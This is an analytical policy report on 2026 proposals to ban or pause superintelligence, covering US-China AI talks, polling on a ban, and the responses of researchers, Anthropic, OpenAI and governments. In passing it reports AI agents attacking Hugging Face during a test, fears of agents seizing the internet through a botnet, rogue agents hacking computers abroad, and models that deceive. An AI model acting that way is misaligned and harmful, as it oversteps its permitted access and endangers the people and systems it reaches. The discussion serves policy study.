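The US and China are discussing AI risks but have not announced negotiations on a cap or a ban. Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The discussion excluded chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that he also wanted the two countries to agree on the main dangers, such as "uncontrollable agents", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Such an agreement would be useful in an assurance game, where countries are more likely to stop if they both take the risk seriously.

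After Trump met President Xi Jinping later that week, their governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", as Trump does. The talks therefore don't necessarily concern the systems the two bills would ban. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

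Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that before the channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The pending AI Kill Switch Act would create such a reporting duty in the United States. The channel would likely be used if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. It could help keep a rogue agent's attack from being mistaken for a deliberate one, but it would not stop either country from building more capable agents.

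The two governments had scheduled their next exchange for November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that a formal session of the dialogue had taken place.

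Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ reports that there were no details of what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them. The same day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Biden and Xi's narrower 2024 commitment, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, did appear in an official account of their meeting.

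Xi's public position is that China and the United States should "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to Chinese accounts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A government could use that principle to justify either banning uncontrollable systems or building a superintelligence that it believed it could control. Xi's statement sets no limit on capability or training compute and does not commit China to stop if the United States does. It is therefore weak evidence that China would join a ban, though it is a reason not to assume that China would refuse.

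Chip controls may make even modest talks harder. On the day the presidents met, a new American rule took effect requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to several countries where Chinese firms rent computing power. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chances of AI safety talks had probably fallen since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing no longer knew whom in Washington to talk to. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

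## What the public says in polls

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, and a majority oppose building superintelligence, according to recent polls. But support for a ban or pause on more powerful AI ranged from 21 to 68 percent in 2026 polls, depending mainly on how pollsters described the policy and what alternative they offered.

### Polls about superintelligence

Data for Progress, a progressive American polling organisation, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal in September, and 68 percent supported it. Common Dreams reports that 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans.

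The question combined the temporary pause with the permanent ban, so people who supported only one of them couldn't say so. The results came out on 10 September, almost two weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, so respondents were judging a description of the plan, not the final text.

Other polls cover only superintelligence. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58 percent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building it. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, ran the survey at the end of September and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. About 61 percent of the voters thought people would keep little or no control over it. Voters can oppose building superintelligence without wanting to make it a crime.

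The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll is more useful here because it separated people who never want superintelligence from people who want it only once it is safe. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results from 2,000 adults surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64 percent were "not bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions. That figure combines the 30 percent who said nobody should ever develop it with the 34 percent who would allow it only after somebody had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16 percent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

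The poll is therefore much stronger evidence of public support for a conditional ban than for the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, though some of the 34 percent might still accept a permanent ban if the only alternative were no law.

Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. It said that many researchers expect AI to go quickly from expert-level to superhuman, potentially within months or even weeks, and that people disagree about whether anyone should build superhuman systems. Such a description helps people who have never thought about the subject, but their answers may depend on what the pollster chose to tell them.

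Respondents also rated possible benefits and risks. Some 58 percent called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to. Another 23 percent called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop it. That figure was almost the same for every other risk on the list, so some people probably misread the question, which asked about good and bad reasons *not* to do something.

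Majorities opposed smarter-than-human AI well before the incidents of 2026. In 2023, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, an American non-profit, found that 63 percent of American adults supported a ban. In Britain, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and 60 percent favoured outlawing the development of smarter-than-human models. The pollsters asked different questions, so the similar results don't show that opinion stayed constant.

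### Polls about AI in general

Most surveys ask about AI as a whole, so they are better evidence of public opinion on the American pause, which would affect nearly every new frontier model, than on the permanent ban.

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed American adults for Politico in the days after Dario Amodei called on companies to slow down. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48 percent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31 percent wanted to continue and 22 percent didn't know. People who voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election favoured a pause by 58 to 28 percent. Republican voters were more evenly divided, at 44 to 40.

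Fewer people choose to stop AI development when they can choose to slow it down instead. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options. 30 percent of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said companies should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it completely. The word "completely" probably put off some people who would have accepted a temporary halt.

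*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might support a cap or a ban, or might only want companies to test their products for longer.

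| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Choice offered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a pause and ban together | 68% support |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause or continue | 48% pause |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Several speeds, including a complete stop | Most want to slow down |
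| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | Four options on the pace of development | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

### Why one poll found 68 percent and another 48

A difference of 20 points is too large to be luck. Random error in samples of this size is usually two or three points.

Part of the difference comes from people who didn't take a side. They made up 7 percent of the Data for Progress sample and 22 percent of Politico's. Among people who chose a side, support rises to 73 percent in the first poll and 61 percent in the second, which reduces the gap to 12 points. The undecided people might have split differently if pressed.

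"Don't know" answers have a similar effect on polls about the speed of AI. Climate Power (2026), an American campaign group, published a January survey of 8,559 people in which 57 percent said AI was moving too fast and 15 percent weren't sure. Without the unsure group, the figure is 67 percent, close to the 64 percent in the AP-NORC survey, where almost everybody gave an opinion. In a May Economist/YouGov poll, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 71 percent said AI was moving too fast.

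Differences between the questions probably explain much of the remaining 12 points. Data for Progress asked whether people supported a proposal, and survey respondents tend to agree with proposals put to them. Politico asked people to choose between reducing risks and getting more benefits, so supporting a pause meant giving something up. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the international version of the poll, people who chose a pause were saying that AI is already good enough, while those who chose to continue did so for "significant benefits".

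The two polls also sampled different populations. Likely voters are older on average than all adults, but it isn't clear that this raises support for a ban. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. But the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that in the AP-NORC survey, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than people over 60. Young people may be more excited about AI in general and still think it is moving too fast.

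A campaign group that sponsors a poll can also get a flattering result, even if it counts the answers honestly, by choosing a favourable question or by not publishing a poll that goes badly. Several of the polls that found majorities for a ban have sponsors or pollsters with a political position, including Data for Progress, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. That is a reason to read their questions carefully, but not to assume their figures are wrong. Wording doesn't always make much difference. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about pausing some kinds of AI development, support stayed between 58 and 61 percent across different versions of the question.

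### One ban, two alternatives

The alternative offered in a poll can affect the result far more than the wording does. In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose one policy from each of three pairs (full questions in *AI Toplines*, 2026). The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until further research had proved them safe. Under "no regulation", only the users of AI would be responsible for illegal activity. "Guardrails" would require developers to take safety and security measures against extreme risks.

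| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the same ban fell from 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation to 21 percent when the alternative was guardrails. So at least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over guardrails. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that the 63 percent "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

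In the Future of Life Institute's poll, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. At least a third must have supported both, although companies can't develop AI slowly and pause at the same time. This overlap is a good reason not to treat 68 percent support for the Sanders–Casar proposal as proof that voters prefer it to milder laws.

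The guardrails question was worded rather favorably. It described the measures as including preventing AI from "evading human control", which supporters of a ban say nobody knows how to do. Voters who took the description literally could expect guardrails to provide the main benefit of a ban without giving up better AI. A fairer question would mention that experts disagree about whether the guardrails would work.

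The ban in the question also covered every system more powerful than today's, so it was closer to the American pause than to a ban on superintelligence. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it, and 8 percent disagreed. That question mentioned no drawbacks or alternatives, so the 82 percent figure is probably inflated. The two results are still compatible, since a voter might want companies to keep improving their models under strict rules but stop before the models outperform people.

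The survey also wasn't a randomised experiment. The institute seems to have put all three pairs to the same people, so answering one pair could have influenced their answers to the next. In a randomised experiment, each voter would see only one pair, and differences between the groups would show the effect of the alternative. The order of the questions seems unlikely to explain much of a 42-point drop, but an inexpensive randomised survey would settle the matter.

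### Questions that mention China or other objections

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which about 8 in 10 favoured careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Most voters chose caution even though the question mentioned China. But "careful" is a mild word. People can favour care and still expect their country to win, and the poll didn't ask whether they would accept losing to China.

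In the CBS survey, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, and most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. These goals would soon conflict unless China slowed down too or the American lead were large enough.

American adults seem to care more about keeping AI under human control than about competing with China. In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans cared more about the competition than Democrats did. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

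In several of its poll questions, the AI Policy Institute gave arguments for both sides before asking for an opinion. None of these questions was about a ban, but the answers show how much support milder rules get when people hear the objections.

| Proposal | Objection given to respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much official control | 65% | 19% |
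| Government testing for national security risks | Too much government influence, slower American development | 59% | 23% |
| Shared international safety standards | Foreign influence, and China continues without restrictions | 55% | 26% |

The proposal that came with a warning about China had the lowest support of the three, and Republicans backed it by only 49 to 33 percent. The warning may have lowered support, or Republicans may dislike international agreements. The institute didn't ask a matching group about shared standards without the warning, so its results can't separate these explanations.

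### Other countries

Politico's poll also covered Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, so it allows a better comparison than separate national surveys. Digi24 reports that support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, while between 30 and 40 percent of adults in each country wanted development to continue. Support was below half in both Germany and the United States, so the figures don't show the majority for a pause across the United States, Canada and Europe that Digi24 describes.

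Americans gave much the same answer as Europeans, even though the European Union regulates AI more strictly and has very few companies developing the most advanced systems. More than half the adults in every country polled saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and in several countries a majority would accept falling behind for a safer approach.

The 51 percent figure is weaker support for the British bill than the 60 percent in ControlAI's poll, but the first question was about pausing AI in general and the second was about outlawing smarter-than-human models. Neither question covered the most controversial parts of Sobel's bill, such as life sentences for people who improve an AI system's hacking skills.

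All six countries are rich Western democracies. The poll is no guide to opinion in China, whose cooperation an international ban would need.

### How much voters care

Many people who fear the worst from AI don't treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June. In the survey, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

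A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction was likely and did rank AI that highly, or about 7 percent of everyone who expected extinction. Those who expected extinction were barely more likely than other voters to call AI a top issue.

Some people may have said "likely" without holding a firm belief, as often happens when a pollster raises an unfamiliar subject. Others may expect the danger to be far off or think that politicians can't prevent it. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the AP-NORC survey compared AI to the film *Terminator* but said he could do nothing to control it. His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

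His priorities aren't unusual. In the AP-NORC survey, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under control. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. Some support for a ban on superintelligence may therefore come from people who mainly want protection from unemployment, fraud or war, though a ban that left today's models on sale would do little to protect them.

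The Argument's survey came before the OpenAI breach in July and the warnings from AI companies in September, so AI may have become more important to voters since. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74 percent of respondents expected AI to become more important to voters.

Mousicos suggested just before the November midterms that fears about AI could influence the result. These polls can't show whether they did, since all were taken before the vote. A large effect on the national result seems unlikely. In late September, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Only 31 percent approved of how Trump was handling AI, but people can dislike his policy and still vote based on prices or immigration. The Democratic victory is poor evidence that voters wanted a ban on superintelligence, although AI could have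 mattered in a close race.

### Votes and polls on data centers

Local ballot measures on data centers are even harder to use as evidence of public opinion on superintelligence. Residents vote on whether to allow a building or change a rule in their own area, and they may object to noise, electricity prices or a tax break for the developer. Someone who votes against a data center because it would use too much water could have no objection to a superintelligence in another state.

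Polls show that these local concerns are important. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports that 18 percent cited water use as a concern about data centers, 18 percent energy and 14 percent broader effects on the environment. Only 14 percent said their main concern was a negative view of AI itself. An Associated Press poll in September found that about 60 percent of voters supported limits on new data centers, with little difference between the parties, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Voters in both parties also worried about water supplies and electricity prices. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centers is distinct from fear of extinction, though both are directed at AI.

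In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57 percent of voters preferred banning a local data center to allowing one with no special rules for its AI. That fell to 38 percent when the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had guardrails. The data center would presumably have used as much water and electricity either way, so some of the opposition must have been about the AI. It wasn't necessarily about superintelligence, because the guardrails also included transparency rules and retraining for workers.

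Ballot measures have an advantage over polls because voters have to live with the result. A town that rejects a data center may lose jobs and tax revenue. Voters who reject one anyway show that they care enough to accept those losses, but the losses are specific to that project.

### What people would give up

The polls on superintelligence measure whether people would give up something they have never used. They are much weaker evidence of how people would view a law that affects products they already have, as the American pause would by stopping updates to covered models.

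Some poll questions do include a drawback. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 9 percent opposed them. Slower development is an abstract loss, though. Most people wouldn't notice if the next model arrived six months late, but they might notice if the assistant they used at work stopped improving for years, or if companies raised prices because nobody could launch a competitor.

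Many people use AI and would have something to lose under a strict law. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 46 percent of adults used AI tools at least weekly. People who worked in AI were the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52 percent, and daily users were also among the most likely groups, at 39 percent. These results suggest that support for a strict law could fall as more people come to depend on AI. They don't prove that using AI makes people oppose restrictions, since enthusiasts are more likely to use it in the first place.

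Most Americans do not reject AI altogether. In Climate Power's survey, 69 percent expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful, but 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future in general and 41 percent were pessimistic. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5 percent of Americans disagreed with the claim that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. People who want AI to advance medical research and improve software may support a narrow ban on superintelligence but oppose a pause that would delay those benefits.

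Support for other policies has fallen sharply when pollsters named a price. In an AP-NORC survey on climate change published in 2019, more than half of Americans said they would pay an extra $1 a month to fight it, but fewer than a third would pay $10. In a similar survey on AI, pollsters could describe the Sanders–Casar pause, tell randomly chosen groups that it would last one year or five, and tell some respondents that their usual chatbot would receive no updates during the pause. Legislators would then have a much better idea of how many supporters a ban would keep after it took effect.

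## How researchers, companies and governments have responded

Many of the researchers, executives and politicians who have called for restraint on AI want to slow its development, not ban superintelligence. Some of the warnings that supporters of a ban quote most often were made by people who oppose one or have taken no public position on it.

### Researchers and company staff

Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the American bill by name when Sanders and Casar introduced it, and Cappelletti quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he wasn't speaking for his employer, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. He called a ban a good change "for the foreseeable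 future", which is weaker than the permanent ban in the bill.

These endorsements deserve some weight because both men know the technology and could damage their careers by criticising it. But a few signatures are very little evidence of what thousands of their colleagues think.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 also came from employees of AI companies. It asked governments to "pace" frontier AI development, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. That is not a call for a ban, and someone could sign the letter and still want companies to build superintelligence eventually. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had reservations about the letter's case but agreed that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. In response, they recommended policies they considered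 worth adopting even if a slowdown turned out to be unnecessary.

Surveys are better evidence of what the field as a whole thinks than open letters are. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It received 2,778 responses, from about 15 percent of those it invited. It asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent chose the current speed and 38 percent chose faster progress. Only 5 percent chose "much slower", the closest option to a pause. In the same survey, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so many researchers apparently saw a serious danger without wanting a drastic slowdown.

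The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about a measure much closer to a ban in a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, published in March 2025. Seventy percent opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there were full safety and control mechanisms. Some may have thought a halt pointless because they didn't expect AGI to arrive, as 76 percent thought developers were unlikely to reach it by scaling up existing methods.

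Neither survey asked about superintelligence, and both came before the incidents of 2026. The researchers who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Still, the results make it hard to claim that most AI researchers supported a ban before last summer, and the open letters don't establish that most do now.

Some researchers object to limits on development in principle. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the proposed six-month pause in 2023. He accepted rules for products that reach consumers but saw no point in regulating research and development, which both bills would regulate. His distinction works well for ordinary software, which usually can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it, but AI systems can do harm before they are released, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

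Others doubt the companies' warnings. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause because AI was starting to speed up its own development. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Scientific American notes that a few days earlier Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics saw the warnings as a business strategy. A business motive could explain why an executive would exaggerate, but it explains less well why an employee would endorse a bill that could dissolve the company.

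### Amodei's slower pace

Dario Amodei asked for stronger government action in each of three essays in 2026, but he still rejects a halt. In June he wanted mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he had concluded that testing wasn't enough, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

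His reasons were that AI was helping to build its successors much faster than before, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so he thought researchers would have learned little by studying them longer. He compared that to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good argument against pausing too early. It also means he expects researchers to learn what they need from systems they can still control, which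 Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

His September plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators nearly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging", presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
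3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg, who wants everyone to have superintelligence, remains the most prominent dissenter.

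On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Under pacing, the government would block companies from training or deploying models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, the Associated Press reports in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This would be a legal cap on capability, though a company could exceed it by improving its safeguards.

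He is therefore closer to supporters of a conditional ban than his language suggests. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which rules out both the American bill's pause and its permanent ban. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

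In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. It's a good question, because an enforceable international agreement would remove only the first of Amodei's three reasons. If he would still refuse, his main disagreement with Sanders is about whether people can control a superintelligence, and China is secondary.

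Casar replied to the November essay that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Other critics objected to the details. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the proposed speed limit could make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks this would let the industry get "dangerously close" to full self-improvement. If the wait were the only delay, companies could develop about four generations of models a year with a 90-day wait, or about six with a 60-day wait. Training and testing would add time, but probably less as AI does more of the work.

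Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object more broadly that regulators can't reliably judge what a model might do in future, so approving models one at a time would give dangerous projects official approval. The same objection applies to the approvals that would follow the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. A halt based on training compute avoids this problem, at least for a while.

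### Lobbying and money

Amodei's critics also doubt that Anthropic, his company, will support the laws he describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay. But he says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic threat. In the essay, Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws and wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard.

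Bullock suspects that Anthropic wants to automate its research with as little oversight as possible. This is a guess about motives, but he proposes a fair test, in which somebody writes the bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill.

Companies and their leaders have also put a lot of money into politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours a single national framework over strict state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both commitments came before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, so they don't measure spending for or against a ban.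 Still, they suggest that legislators who try to restrict the industry can expect well-funded opponents, and perhaps some well-funded allies.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to giving the companies this much influence. He accepts that competition encourages recklessness, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A slowdown might help the leader stay ahead. That is a reason for a government to set the pace, but not necessarily to reject a slower pace.

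How much slowing down hurts Anthropic is also uncertain. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and Amodei calls the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors evidently didn't rush to sell.

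### OpenAI's adjustable limit

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Brockman defend the idea of limits that rise as safety improves. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future, and call on every leading company to make the same commitment. The promise is conditional, and as things stand OpenAI would decide whether the condition had been met. They say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they leave open what part governments would play.

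The suggested measure, perplexity, comes from an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes comparing models by how well they predict the next token in text they haven't seen before. The usual formula for log-perplexity is

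$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where N is the number of tokens and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. The table converts Pachocki's figures into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token, assuming that he uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
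|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects models in the last row to have important new abilities but doesn't know what those will be.

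A perplexity limit would have two advantages over the legal tests in the American bill. Unlike a compute threshold, it wouldn't loosen as training became more efficient, because it measures the trained model's performance. Developers can also forecast the score. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final result on this kind of test from smaller models, some trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. A regulator could therefore forbid a training run before it started, which isn't possible with most tests of ability.

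But the measure has a very large gap, which Pachocki acknowledges. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity. A company could train a model exactly to the limit, then use further training to make it better at hacking or AI research. He also admits that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that floor, a tiny improvement in the score could mean a large jump in ability.

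Comparing companies would also be difficult. Pachocki's figures are for OpenAI's internal codebase, so outsiders can't check them. Companies also train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, which affects the score. Even small effects matter, because only about ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT from one that solves open problems. A developer could also make its model appear under the limit by training it on less of the kind of text the test used. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks the companies' scores aren't directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers warn that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

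OpenAI has also asked for legislation, but not for a legal limit on intelligence. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the company's requests included common tests, independent assessment, incident reports and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment.

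On self-improvement, OpenAI comes closer to accepting a prohibition. It said in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that Pachocki favoured combining better oversight with a coordinated slowdown when necessary. The Sanders–Casar bill also targets self-improvement, but without a promise to allow it later.

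### Governments

President Trump opposes both a ban and a slowdown. He told the United Nations in September that he wouldn't stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", Common Dreams reports. Sanders told the Associated Press that Trump was mainly worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. The order directs federal agencies but can't stop Congress from passing a licensing law, and a later president could revoke it. Trump's veto is a much bigger obstacle to such a law, though he does accept some voluntary oversight. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, advocates steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators.

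The most detailed alternative to a ban in the House of Representatives is a draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in early June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It would stop states from making their own rules on how companies develop models. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint* that people were already arguing about this part of the 269-page draft.

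Preemption would still let Congress ban superintelligence, but it could stop California or New York from doing so first. Both states have already passed laws on frontier models that went further than anything in Congress. That month, OpenAI suggested a different arrangement, which it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones.

The British government refused to back Sobel's bill on the day he presented it. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Ministers had also rejected a kill switch, so it isn't clear which measures they would accept.

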